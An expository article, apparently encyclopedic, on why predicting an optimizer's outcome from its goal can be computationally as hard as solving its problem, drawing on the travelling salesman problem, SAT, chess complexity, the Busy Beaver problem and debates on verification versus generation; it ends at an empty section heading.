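# Computational hardness of predicting where an optimizer ends up

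## The claim that predicting an agent from its goal means solving its problem

Goal-based prediction means predicting what an agent will do from its objective and its situation, without its code or a record of its reasoning. The agent may be any optimizer, meaning a process such as a person, a program or a training run that selects outcomes by how well they score on an objective. People predict each other this way all the time, usually without effort. Computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, gives a reason to think this cannot always be so easy. Working out what best serves a goal takes computation, and for many goals nobody knows a fast way to do it.

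A delivery van must visit 20 addresses, including its depot, by the shortest round trip. Anyone with the map knows the van's goal completely. The driver has 19 choices for the first stop after the depot, 18 for the next, and so on, which makes 19! orders. This counts each loop twice, once in each direction, so there are 19!/2 different tours, about 6.1 × 10¹⁶. A computer that measured a billion tours every second would need almost two years to check them all. Someone who knows the goal can tell which of two tours is better, but they still have to find the shortest one. This is the travelling salesman problem, and each map with its stops is an instance of it.

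The general argument runs as follows:

1. The agent brings about the outcome that best serves its goal.
2. The goal supplies only a score for each possible outcome.
3. So finding out which outcome the agent will bring about means finding the best-scoring one, which is the agent's own problem.

Suppose the van always drives the shortest tour, and a program can take any map and any list of stops and always print the tour the van will drive. That program finds shortest tours, even if it works differently from the van's planner. So if no fast method for finding shortest tours exists, no fast program of this kind exists either. The argument requires the program to give the right answer, every time, on every map, and most ways of avoiding the conclusion relax one of those three conditions.

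### Dennett's chess computer

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) gave an early description of the method and its weakness. Dennett considers someone playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its moves. The player could follow the program's instructions step by step (the design stance) or trace the physical events in the hardware (the physical stance), but Dennett thought the best chess computers of the day were already too complex for either. The player's best hope is therefore to work out the best move and expect the machine to make it. This third approach, the Intentional stance, assumes that the machine will run as designed and that the design is optimal.

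Dennett called such predictions "very precarious". The player may misjudge what information the machine has, or the machine's goals may leave several moves equally good. The method also requires the player to find the best move, so it doesn't help a player who is worse at this than the machine. Dennett still thought the predictions were right often enough to be useful. It helped that strong players in 1971 could beat the machines.

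In his other example, a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, and everyone knows which way the mouse will go. As in chess, we ascribe a goal, work out what serves it best, and expect the agent to do that. But the mouse has only two options and one is plainly better, so working out the best option, which is the hard step in chess, is trivial here.

*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment, holds that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones when perfect play is out of reach. Anyone who knew where Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. This is the same inference as the one about the van, but Vinge's Principle compares two players, so it does not apply to a predictor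 with a faster computer. The argument from complexity applies to every predictor, because it concerns how much work it takes to find the answer.

### What there is to predict, and ways of predicting it

Someone who asks what the van will do may want the exact outcome, which is the full order of stops. Someone buying fuel wants only the score, here the length of the round. Someone who knows which routing software the firm runs may want to know which of several good tours that software will reach. Much routing software starts from some tour and improves it by exchanging a few road links at a time until it reaches a local optimum, a solution that no small permitted change improves. A map can have a great many local optima that are close in length but quite different in order. Even with the same goal, where the software ends up depends on its starting tour and on its pivot rule, the rule by which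 it chooses among several improving steps.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to show that predicting an optimizer's score is different from predicting the exact outcome. Suppose that at every turn of a game against Deep Blue you assign a probability to each legal move. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is bad news if Deep Blue plays it and good news if RandomBlue does. Knowing that Deep Blue plays to win therefore gives you information about how the game will end that isn't in your move-by-move forecast.

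There are four ways to predict an agent, and only some require no information beyond its goal. The obvious one is to solve the agent's problem by any method that works. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (Cook, Held and Helsgaun, 2021) did this for 1,107 real Amazon delivery routes in the United States, which average about 148 stops. Concorde, a program that finds provably shortest tours, took an average of 142 seconds per route, using a conversion that Cook, Held and Helsgaun acknowledge is inefficient. Their own local-search program found the shortest tour for every route, taking at most 20 seconds each on a laptop.

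Predicting an agent by running its own code is an example of Dennett's design stance. A reader commenting on Arbital's entry points out that someone could in principle predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through all its calculations on paper, but concedes that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. Simulation of this kind generally takes about as much computing as the agent uses. It reproduces the agent's mistakes, which solving the problem does not, but it is no longer goal-based prediction because it requires the agent's code.

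A predictor can also learn from past outputs. In 2021 Amazon and MIT released 6,112 delivery routes with the order in which drivers visited the stops, and ran a competition to predict that order on new routes. In *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) applied inverse optimization to these data, searching for an objective under which the drivers' past decisions were nearly optimal. Drivers tend to finish one zone, a small group of neighbouring stops, before starting the next, and to work through related zones together. The competition's error score is 0 for a perfect match. On 3,072 test routes, ordering the zones by distance alone scored 0.0633. Fitting the zone-to-zone costs to past routes reduced the error to 0.0571, and adding rewards for staying within clusters of zones reduced it to 0.0533.

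The gain is modest, and it weakens the argument less than it may seem to. Holani and colleagues learn a better statement of the drivers' goal, but to turn it into a prediction, their program still solves one travelling salesman problem over the zones and then another over the stops. A learner could skip that step by mapping situations directly to actions, but they note that it might then predict decisions that do not fit the expert's objectives. Even with more computing power, a learner is limited by what past behaviour reveals about an agent's actions in new environments. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assuming that a world model guides the agent. Some outputs may also be computationally hard to learn to predict, a possibility behind the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that predictors face a harder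 task than imitators.

The remaining way to predict the outcome is to use special structure in the problem. If the 20 addresses are evenly spaced around a ring road, the shortest round trip follows the ring, and nobody needs to compare 6.1 × 10¹⁶ tours to find it. Arbital allows the same exception for games. In a domain that is simple and closed enough, the predictor may already know the optimal play, as most adults do for noughts and crosses.

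### How complexity theory measures difficulty

Whether we can practically predict an agent by solving its problem depends on how the work grows with the size of the instance. A problem is solvable in polynomial time if some method solves every instance of size n in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems solvable in polynomial time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of deciding whether two numbers share a factor greater than 1. Euclid's algorithm does this with at most about five divisions per digit, or about 2,000 for two 400-digit numbers.

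Richard Bellman and, independently, Michael Held and Richard Karp proposed the best-known exact method for the travelling salesman problem in 1962. It builds up shortest partial routes over ever larger sets of stops and takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps. For 20 stops that is about 400 million steps, which a computer can do in seconds. For 60 stops it is about 4 × 10²¹, which would take more than 100,000 years at a billion steps a second. Routing a van to 20 addresses is therefore not a hard case, although there are too many possible tours to check one by one.

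NP is the class of decision problems, or yes-or-no questions, in which every "yes" has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a long time to assemble but is easy to check once finished. The decision version of the travelling salesman problem, the question of whether there is a tour of at most, say, 50 kilometres, is in NP because anyone given such a tour can check its length by adding up the distances.

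A reduction rewrites one problem as another, so that a solver for the second also solves the first. Cook and colleagues needed one because Concorde accepts only symmetric maps, where travel takes the same time in both directions, but in a city the drive from A to B may take longer than the drive back. They split every stop into an arrival point and a departure point, with a link between them that the tour must use. The shortest tour of the doubled map then yields the shortest tour of the original. Any fast method for symmetric maps therefore also gives a fast method for asymmetric ones, so the symmetric problem is at least as hard, apart from the small amount of extra work the rewriting takes.

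A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Finding the shortest tour is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, so whether P equals NP is still an open question. Most researchers expect that they differ, and the argument about vans depends on P and NP being different.

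PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding who wins from a given position in Hex, a board game in which two players take turns filling cells. A program can play out every continuation one at a time, remembering only the current one, which takes little memory but a very long time on large boards. Deciding the winner in Hex on boards of any size is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in the class, and researchers believe such problems are harder than those in NP. A winning strategy needs an answer to every reply, and nobody knows how to turn that into a proof that someone could check quickly.

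All these classes are based on the worst case. A method's running time at size n is the longest it takes on any instance of that size, however rare. For example, half of all whole numbers are even, so the last digit is enough to find a factor, but there are 400-digit numbers that nobody can factor with existing equipment. The classes also apply only to whole problems, which have infinitely many instances. A single map of 20 stops, or the ordinary 8×8 chessboard, has no complexity class of its own.

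### Where the argument can fail

The goal may not single out one outcome, so a predictor who has done all of the agent's work can still have to guess. If the 20 addresses lie on one straight road with the depot at the end, the shortest round trip is obviously to the far end and back. But the driver can serve each of the 18 addresses in between on the way out or on the way home, so 2¹⁸, or 262,144, delivery orders are equally short. Milder versions are common. University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* describes a provably shortest walk over 383 mountain peaks, which took 0.88 seconds to compute. The walking times are the same uphill and downhill, so the hiker can go round in either direction. On one of the Amazon routes, Cook and colleagues found that the driver worked from south-west to north-east, while the shortest tour that kept zones together ran in the opposite direction.

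A coarse prediction may be enough. On the 1,107 Amazon routes, putting the stops in random order scored 0.915 on the competition's error measure. The shortest tour scored 0.070, so it resembled the drivers' routes without matching them. Keeping each zone's stops together lowered the error to 0.049, and a program given the driver's order of zones, but not the order of stops within them, reached 0.005. The order of zones is enough for a customer who wants to know which part of town the van will reach next. Similarly, an opponent of Deep Blue can predict who will win without predicting its moves.

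Typical instances of a hard problem may be easy. University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* reports a provably shortest tour of nearly 82,000 stops, which an international team computed between December 2024 and March 2025. The number of possible tours is roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeros, and the team did not enumerate them. One program found a very good tour, and another used linear programming to prove that no shorter one exists. This method at first allows the salesman to take fractions of roads, then adds constraints until the best tour emerges. Newspapers still regularly report that even small travelling salesman problems defeat modern computers, and the Waterloo page quotes a claim in the Washington Post that 22 cities would take a laptop 1,000 years. If P and NP differ, every fast method for the travelling salesman problem must fail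 on some maps, but delivery vans may never encounter those maps.

The most fundamental objection is that the agent may itself be too weak to find the optimum, which the argument assumes it can find. If no fast method finds the shortest tour, the van's planner has no fast method either, and on a hard map it will produce a longer tour. The argument therefore works only if the agent can do what the predictor cannot, because it has more computing power, more time or knowledge that the predictor lacks. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian distinguish a perfectly rational agent, which acts at every instant to maximize its expected utility, from a bounded-optimal one, which behaves as well as its computing resources permit. Predicting a bounded-optimal agent requires knowing its resources as well as its goal, and probably a good deal about its program.

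It is hard to tell an agent that optimizes poorly from one whose goal the predictor has got wrong. The Amazon drivers' tours took on average 12.9% longer than the shortest ones. But Amazon gives its drivers computed tours, and the drivers change them for parking, traffic and stops that are convenient to serve together. Cook and colleagues therefore interpret the extra time as a sign of constraints that travel time leaves out, rather than of poor optimization.

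When the agent is weak, a predictor can still assign probabilities to its choices. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan does this for chess in *Time and Difficulty* (2024). A strong chess program assigns a value to every legal move, and his model converts those values into the probability that a player of limited rationality will choose each move. This method still requires the computation needed to solve the position, because the values come from a program that has already searched it.

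## Finding a solution versus checking one

Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the clearest example of how much we can learn from an optimizer's goal. An instance is a formula whose variables can each be true or false, and a solution is a choice of values that makes the formula true. SAT is NP-hard. A SAT solver is a program that looks for solutions, and anyone who sees the formula knows exactly what counts as success.

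### A goal with two correct outcomes

Consider the formula

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z).

Each bracket is a clause, and all three clauses must be true. If x is true, the first clause holds, the second requires z to be true, and the third requires y to be false. This gives the solution (1, 0, 1), with the values in the order x, y, z and with 1 for true and 0 for false. If x is false, the first clause requires y to be true, the second holds, and the third then requires z to be false, which gives (0, 1, 0). x has no other possible values, so the formula has exactly two solutions.

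Many SAT solvers guess a value for one variable, follow the consequences, and try the other value if they reach a contradiction. On the same formula, a solver that tries x = true first returns (1, 0, 1), and a solver that tries x = false first returns (0, 1, 0). Both assignments satisfy the formula, so someone who knows only the solver's goal can narrow the eight possible assignments down to these two, but then has to guess.

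This ambiguity is unrelated to computational difficulty. When no clause in a SAT formula has more than two variables, a solver can keep any guess that doesn't lead to a contradiction, so it finishes quickly even on long formulas. SAT becomes NP-hard once clauses can have three variables.

### A predictor that is always right is a solver

Since the goal may allow several outputs, suppose we ask less of the predictor. It doesn't have to name the solution that the solver will return, only some correct one. Even this is as hard as solving the formula:

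1. Let G be a program that receives a formula and names a value for each variable. Assume that whenever the formula has a solution, the values G names are a solution.
2. Take any formula, run G on it, put the values into the formula and evaluate every clause. The check takes one pass through the formula.
3. If every clause is true, we have found a solution. If some clause is false, the formula has no solution, because G would have named one.

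G and the check together therefore solve SAT, and the check adds only the time needed to read the formula once. If G ran in polynomial time, P would equal NP. A predictor that gives the exact output of a solver that never fails also satisfies the assumption in step 1, so the proof covers it too. Conversely, any SAT solver can serve as G, so the fastest possible G takes essentially as long as the fastest possible solver.

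The proof holds however G works, so it applies to both hand-written programs and trained models, but it assumes that the agent always succeeds. Real solvers run out of time on some formulas, and a program that only had to match a real solver could sometimes be right by predicting that the solver will run out of time.

Accepting a less reliable G doesn't make it much easier to build, because answers can be checked quickly. Suppose G uses random choices and, on any formula that has a solution, finds one only 1% of the time. We can run it 1,000 times and check every answer. The chance that all 1,000 runs fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. But if G is right on 99% of formulas and always wrong on the rest, repeating it doesn't help on the formulas it gets wrong.

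### Having only one solution does not make it easy to find

If a formula has exactly one solution, the goal fully determines the outcome, but this doesn't make the solution easier to find in general. Valiant and Vazirani (1986), in *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions*, showed this by turning any formula that has solutions into one that, with reasonable probability, has exactly one.

The method adds random constraints. For each constraint, a coin flip for each variable decides whether to include it, and one more flip decides whether the number of true variables among those included must be even or odd. In the formula above, if the constraint includes only x and requires an even number, x must be false and only (0, 1, 0) remains. If the constraint includes x and y, both solutions have exactly one true variable among the two, so the constraint either keeps both or removes both. A constraint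 leaves exactly one solution when it includes an odd number of variables. This is true of four of the eight possible choices of variables, so one random constraint leaves exactly one solution half the time.

Each constraint keeps any given solution with probability 1/2, so k constraints keep it with probability 1/2ᵏ. If the formula has S solutions, the expected number of survivors is p = S/2ᵏ. Any two solutions survive independently of each other, so exactly one of the S solutions survives with probability at least p(1 − p), which is at least 3/16 when p is between 1/4 and 1/2. We don't know S, but for a satisfiable formula with n variables, one of the n values of k from 2 to n + 1 puts p in that range. Choosing k at random from these values therefore leaves a single solution with probability at least 3/(16n), or about 1 in 530 for 100 variables.

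Suppose a program can predict the solver's output only on formulas with exactly one solution, and may be wrong on all others. It could still be used to solve any formula by adding random constraints, running the program, and checking its answer against the original formula. For 100 variables, the chance that 5,000 attempts all miss an existing solution is less than 1 in 10,000. So a fast predictor for formulas with one solution would give a fast randomized solver for all formulas. Oliveira (2022) states this conclusion as NP = RP in *Lecture 14* of a graduate course at Waterloo. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast randomized method never wrongly answers "yes" and, when the correct answer is "yes", gives it with probability at least one half. Most researchers think NP = RP is about as unlikely as P = NP.

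The theorem doesn't show that P would equal NP if the single-solution case were easy. Beigel, Buhrman and Fortnow, in *NP Might Not Be As Easy As Detecting Unique Solutions*, constructed a setting in which every program can consult a black box in a single step. In that setting, formulas with at most one solution are easy, yet P and NP differ. A proof of that stronger result would therefore have to use methods that fail when programs have such a box, and many standard proofs in complexity theory work just as well with one. The low success rate of the random constraints also looks hard to improve. Dell, Kabanets and colleagues, in *Is Valiant–Vazirani’s Isolation Probability Improvable?*, argue that a much more reliable procedure would have consequences for NP that few researchers expect. The low success rate matters little for the predictor, since checking filters out the failures.

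Valiant and Vazirani related their theorem to cryptography, which needs problems whose solutions are unique but hard to find. They thought the theorem strengthened the belief that such problems exist.

Agents with even slight preferences among solutions usually have a single best one. Suppose each variable has a weight, chosen at random from the whole numbers 1 to 10, and the solver returns the solution whose true variables have the lowest total weight. In the three-variable formula, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) tie only when the weights of x and z add up to the weight of y, which happens in 45 of the 1,000 equally likely cases. The isolation lemma generalizes this, and Fortnow and Gasarch (2015) describe a short proof of it by Noam Ta-Shma. With n variables and weights from 1 to m, the lowest-weight solution is unique with probability at least (1 − 1/m)ⁿ, whatever the formula. For 100 variables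 and weights up to 10,000, that is over 99%. The weights usually remove the ambiguity, but the predictor now has to find the lowest-weight solution, which is at least as hard as finding any solution.

### What a predictor who cannot search can still do

Someone without the computing power to solve a formula can still test a proposed outcome. The assignment (1, 1, 0) makes the second clause false, so a working solver won't return it. Any assignment with x true and z false fails that clause, whatever the value of y, so one test can rule out several outcomes.

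Finding a solution can be vastly harder than checking one. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, John D. Cook (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Checking an answer takes a split second, but finding one is practically impossible. Here the goal does determine the outcome, since a number has only one set of prime factors. A predictor knows that a successful agent will print those two primes, but can't work out what they are.

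Checking is useful when predictions come from another source, because we don't need to trust the source or know how it reached them. If two people disagree about which route the van from the earlier example will take, we can measure both routes. Assuming the van drives the shortest tour, the longer one is wrong.

Checking outcomes one at a time doesn't replace a search, though, because a formula with 100 variables has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ assignments, too many to test. Passing the check also shows only that the solver could return an outcome. For the formula above, (1, 0, 1) passes, but the solver may return (0, 1, 0). To be sure, the predictor would have to know that no other solution exists, which is itself a hard question. Valiant and Vazirani showed, again using random reductions, that deciding whether a formula has exactly one solution is hard for a class called Dᵖ. Problems in that class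 combine a "yes" to one NP question with a "no" to another. Here the two questions are whether the formula has a solution and whether it has a second one.

### Goals whose best outcome is hard to check

A predictor can check a satisfying assignment without knowing about any others, because the assignment only has to be good enough. When an agent wants the best outcome, the predictor has to compare the proposed action with everything else the agent could have done.

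The van's route is the simplest case. Anyone can add up the length of a proposed tour, but that doesn't tell them whether it is the shortest. A shorter tour would prove that it isn't, but finding one may be hard. Nobody knows a way of proving a tour is the shortest that gives a short proof for every map. If short proofs always existed, then every "no" answer to an NP question would have a short proof, just as every "yes" answer does, and most researchers doubt this. Some maps still have manageable proofs, as the map of nearly 82,000 Korean bars did, but nothing guarantees that every map does.

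Chess on larger boards is harder still. The survey *Playing Games with Algorithms* describes a version that Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied in 1981, with an n × n board, one king per side, and numbers of pawns, bishops, rooks and queens that grow with the board. The task is to determine from an arbitrary position who can force checkmate. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that this problem is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in time that grows exponentially with the size of the instance.

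*A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) summarizes the two-part proof. For the first part, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein started from a game that earlier work had shown to be EXPTIME-hard. In this game, two players take turns changing the value of one of their own variables, and each player loses if their own formula is true after their move. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein arranged chess pieces to imitate the game, so that if the second player's formula becomes true, a White queen can escape along a prepared path and checkmate the Black king. White can therefore force a win exactly when the first player can win the formula game. The second part is easier because a brute-force search can determine the winner in exponential time.

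This hardness is better established than that of the van problem, which depends on P and NP being different. Mathematicians have proved that some problems solvable in exponential time cannot be solved in polynomial time. So no polynomial-time program can determine who wins from every position on an n × n board.

Predicting moves is a slightly different task from deciding who wins, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But if a fast program always named the best move, we could find the winner by letting it play against itself. The best move here means the quickest forced win or, for the losing side, the longest resistance. This would need only enough memory for the current position and a move counter. If the count passed the total number of possible positions without a checkmate, neither side could force a win. The game might last exponentially long, so this method isn't fast, but it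 would place every problem in EXPTIME inside PSPACE, and few researchers expect that.

Confirming that a proposed move wins is no easier than finding a winning move. As in Hex, nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that a strategy wins, and if such a proof always existed, NP would equal EXPTIME.

The difficulty depends on the rules as well as on the goal. In *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History*, Bläser and Czerner (2026) compare three versions of chess on large boards, all with checkmate as the goal. If the game is a draw after a limited number of moves without progress, as in a result by James Storer, deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete. Without such a rule, it is EXPTIME-complete. If the rules forbid any position from occurring twice, it is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory, because the players must keep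 track of the game's whole history.

These proofs use positions chosen to make the argument work. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein admitted that players would have a hard time reaching theirs from any reasonable start. We can therefore infer little from the theorem about the positions that arise in ordinary games. Fraenkel later pointed out that nim, in which players take counters from heaps, can have more possible moves than chess but has a very easy winning strategy, so the number of possible moves is not what makes chess hard.

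For some goals, no amount of computing power is enough. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules, one set for each of its internal states. In 1962 Tibor Radó defined the Busy Beaver problem, which is to find a machine that runs for the most steps among all machines with n states and two symbols that start on a tape of zeros and eventually halt. The goal fits in one sentence, and for every n there is a maximum number of steps, S(n).

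No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could tell whether any given n-state machine halts on a tape of zeros by running it for S(n) steps, since a machine still running after that would never stop. But Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no program can decide this for every machine. So no program can be a perfect Busy Beaver agent, or predict what one would produce for every n. An actual agent with this goal will fall short at some size, and its goal doesn't determine how.

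Particular values can still be determined. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that S(5) = 47,176,870. Their proof, which was checked by the proof assistant Coq, enumerates 181,385,789 five-state machines and determines whether each one halts. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a machine that halts after exactly this many steps. Confirming that only required running the machine, but proving that no other halting five-state machine runs longer took about 35 more years.

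### Whether checking is easier than finding in general

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking a solution is not always easier than finding one. People who know about P and NP often conclude that it is, but NP contains, roughly, only the problems whose solutions are easy to verify. His counterexample, based on the halting problem, is the task of writing a program that halts. This is easy, but no method can determine for every program whether it halts.

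A predictor can be confident that a competent agent with this goal will produce a program that halts. But infinitely many programs halt, so the predictor can infer almost nothing from the goal about which one the agent will produce. The predictor may also be unable to tell whether a particular program meets the goal. The argument about the van relies on the goal supplying a score for each outcome, and here no general method can compute that score.

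The most common reply was that Wentworth compares two different tasks. Whoever writes the program can choose an obvious case, such as a program without loops, but the verifier has to handle any program. One commenter compared this to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Making a 12-inch pile is easy and judging a 6.0000001-inch pile is hard, but the judge can ask for a taller one. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt.

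A more formal reply holds the instance fixed. Suppose some method can find a proof whenever the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes". A verifier can then ignore any proof it receives and run that method itself, so if we are free to choose the proof system, verifying never has to take more computation than generating. This describes the predictor's position well, because the predictor and the agent face the same instance. For example, anyone who can find the shortest tour of a map can check a proposed tour by finding the shortest one and comparing the two lengths. The reply does not apply to Wentworth's example, because there the program is both the instance and what the agent produces.

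Another commenter suggested a tidier example, numbers that are the product of exactly two primes. Such a number is easy to make, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm that it has this form from the number alone. Checking is easy if the primes are supplied too. What a predictor can check therefore depends on whether it also receives evidence for the outcome.

Wentworth's answer to the sand pile was that verification gets hard when someone is trying to fool the verifier, because the verifier's method must then work on every possible input and an adversary can search for one on which it fails. He argued that secure software is easier to write than to verify. The commenter replied that a security flaw may be hard to notice but is usually easy to confirm once someone else has pointed it out. They had looked at results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking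 code, and found that laypeople could quickly recognize the attacks once told where to look. Wentworth countered that people would rarely notice the cases that still fool them, so not having seen any is weak evidence. The commenter answered that such disputes can be settled for software, because anyone who claims to have found a flaw can demonstrate it by attacking the system.

The first two commenters could both be right, since they are discussing different claims. A third pointed out that confirming flaws one by one never establishes that none remain. Likewise, finding a shorter tour for the van proves that a proposed tour isn't the best, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is.

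Wentworth later applied his view to delegation in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, which contrasts it with his understanding of the views of fellow alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The question was whether people can safely hand alignment research to AI systems and check the results. Wentworth argued that most goods in his house are bad in ways he didn't notice when he bought them, and that delegated research would turn out the same way. One reply was that buyers don't need to find every flaw, as long as evaluating a product takes them less effort than making an equally good one themselves.

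Wentworth also argued that most real problems aren't in NP, and gave the example of choosing the fridge that best serves his own long-term values. Nobody could write down a test that only the best fridge would pass. A commenter answered that this is a different kind of difficulty from the one that complexity theory studies. Counting all the solutions of a SAT formula is probably not in NP either, but there is a simple, very slow method: try every assignment and count those that work. For the fridge, no one can describe any method, however slow. A faster computer wouldn't help predict which fridge Wentworth would choose if he chose perfectly, because nobody has stated the goal precisely enough to compute with.

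## Predicting how well an optimizer will do without finding its solution

For many hard problems, predicting how well an agent will do, such as how long the van's route will be, is almost as hard as predicting what it will do, even though the answer is only a number or a yes or no. This is because anyone with a program that reliably predicts the score can use it to work out a solution. For other problems, the score is easy to predict, although nobody knows a fast way to find a solution that achieves it.

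### Turning yes-or-no forecasts into a solution

The decision version of SAT is the question of whether any assignment makes the formula true. Suppose a program F always answers it correctly. For a solver that never fails, F's answer is also a perfect forecast of whether the solver will succeed. We can use F to find a solution to the earlier formula, (x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z), as follows:

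1. Ask F whether the formula has a solution. The answer is yes.
2. Set x to true. The first clause now holds, which leaves z and (not y or not z). Ask F whether this shorter formula has a solution. The answer is yes, so x stays true.
3. Set y to true as well. This leaves z and (not z), and F answers no. Since there is a solution with x true, y must be false in it.
4. With y false, only the clause z remains. Set z to true and ask again. The answer is yes.

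Four questions have produced the solution (1, 0, 1). A formula with n variables takes n + 1 questions, one for the whole formula and one for each variable. If F ran in polynomial time, the procedure would too, and P would equal NP. The procedure also gives the same output as a simple solver that takes the variables in the same order and always tries true first.

The procedure works because a formula with one variable filled in is still a formula, so F works on it too. Course notes from the University of Toronto call a problem self-reducible when a program for its decision version can be used in this way to find solutions. They state that every NP-complete problem (an NP-hard problem that is itself in NP) has this property.

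F has to be right about the altered formulas as well as the original, so a good record on the formulas that people normally give the solver may not be enough. If F wrongly answers yes to the first question, the procedure ends with an assignment that fails when we check it, whereas if F wrongly answers no, we stop there without discovering the mistake.

### Predicting an exact score

The van's score is a length, which we can also find by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose the map gives every distance in whole metres, and we know that the shortest round trip is under 100 kilometres. We ask whether there is a round trip of at most 50,000 metres, then ask the same about 25,000 or 75,000 metres depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so 17 questions are enough to find the exact length.

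We can then recover the tour itself. The 20 addresses have 190 direct links between them. For each link in turn, we ask whether a tour of the same length would still exist without it. If so, we delete the link for good, and if not, we keep it. After 190 questions only 20 links remain, and they form a shortest tour. Chang (1999), in *Bounded Queries, Approximations and the Boolean Hierarchy*, also describes finding the length first and then the order of the stops. So predicting the exact length of the shortest tour on every map is as hard as finding the tour, apart from a polynomial factor.

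Krentel (1988), in *The Complexity of Optimization Problems*, compared problems by how many questions to a SAT oracle are needed to find the optimal score. A SAT oracle is an imaginary device that instantly determines whether a formula has a solution. One of his examples is the size of the largest clique in a network, such as the largest group of people who all know each other. Among 1,000 people, the size is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, so repeatedly halving the range finds it in at most 10 questions. For n people, it takes about log₂ n. The length of the shortest tour through a set of cities can have far more digits. If the distances have n binary digits, the same method takes roughly n questions.

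Krentel proved that if some multiple of log n yes-or-no questions to the oracle were always enough to find the length of the shortest tour, P would equal NP. To see why, suppose a method could find a satisfying assignment for a formula with 100 variables by asking only 14 questions. There are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible sequences of answers, so we could run the method once for each sequence, without the oracle, and check every assignment that comes out. When the number of questions grows like log n, the number of sequences grows only polynomially, so this would be a fast SAT solver. The same argument applies to tours because we can convert a formula into a map where the exact length of the shortest tour reveals a satisfying assignment.

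The size of the largest clique in a network of 1,000 people is a single number no larger than 1,000, so we can find it with about 10 yes/no questions about whether the network has a clique of at least a given size. Complexity Zoo's *OptP*, an entry in an online catalogue of complexity classes, puts clique size in the same group as the largest number of clauses that an assignment can satisfy. Finding the members of the clique could take another 1,000 questions, because we ask of each person whether the network would still have a clique of that size without them, and remove them if it would. Predicting the size within a factor of two takes only four questions, because we only need to place it in one of ten ranges (1, 2 to 3, 4 to 7 and so on). But even one such question can be NP-hard, so needing only a few of them doesn't make the forecast easy.

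### Knowing that a solution exists but not how to find it

Fast tests can show that a 2,000-digit number is not prime without finding any of its factors, and nobody knows how to use those tests to find the factors.

Bellare and Goldwasser (1992), in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, looked for a problem in NP where this gap is unavoidable. The same question can have several kinds of proof, some easier to find than others. For example, a factor proves that a number isn't prime, but since the fast test settles the question by itself, we could also accept an empty proof. Bellare and Goldwasser therefore required that, for every kind of proof, no polynomial-time method can find one, even with an oracle that answers the yes-or-no question.

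They showed that such a problem exists if EE and NEE are different. EE is the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time, about 2 to the power c × 2ⁿ for some constant c. NEE is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that can be checked in that time. The assumption resembles P ≠ NP with much larger time limits. It implies P ≠ NP, but nobody has shown that P ≠ NP implies it.

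The proof uses the same trick as Krentel's. It starts with a problem in NEE but not in EE, and adds blank symbols to every question of n binary digits until it is 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols long, or 65,536 symbols for four digits. A running time that was doubly exponential in the original length is polynomial in the new one, so the lengthened problem is in NP. But it has very few questions, only 30 up to a length of 65,536 symbols. These have about a billion possible combinations of answers, fewer than 65,536². A method that found proofs with the oracle's help could therefore do without the oracle by trying every combination and checking the results. That would solve the original problem in doubly exponential time, which contradicts the assumption that it is not in EE.

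This example is artificial, and it can't be NP-complete, because finding solutions reduces to the yes-or-no question for every NP-complete problem. The yes-or-no question is also hard here, so Bellare and Goldwasser's result doesn't provide a case where success is easy to forecast. They suggested a more natural candidate, the problem of deciding whether a number is a square modulo N. A number x is a square modulo N if some y² leaves the remainder x when divided by N. For example, 4 is a square modulo 15 because 7² = 49 = 3 × 15 + 4. All known ways of proving that x is a square require being able to factor N, and nobody knows whether an oracle that recognizes squares would help with factoring.

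### When success is certain in advance

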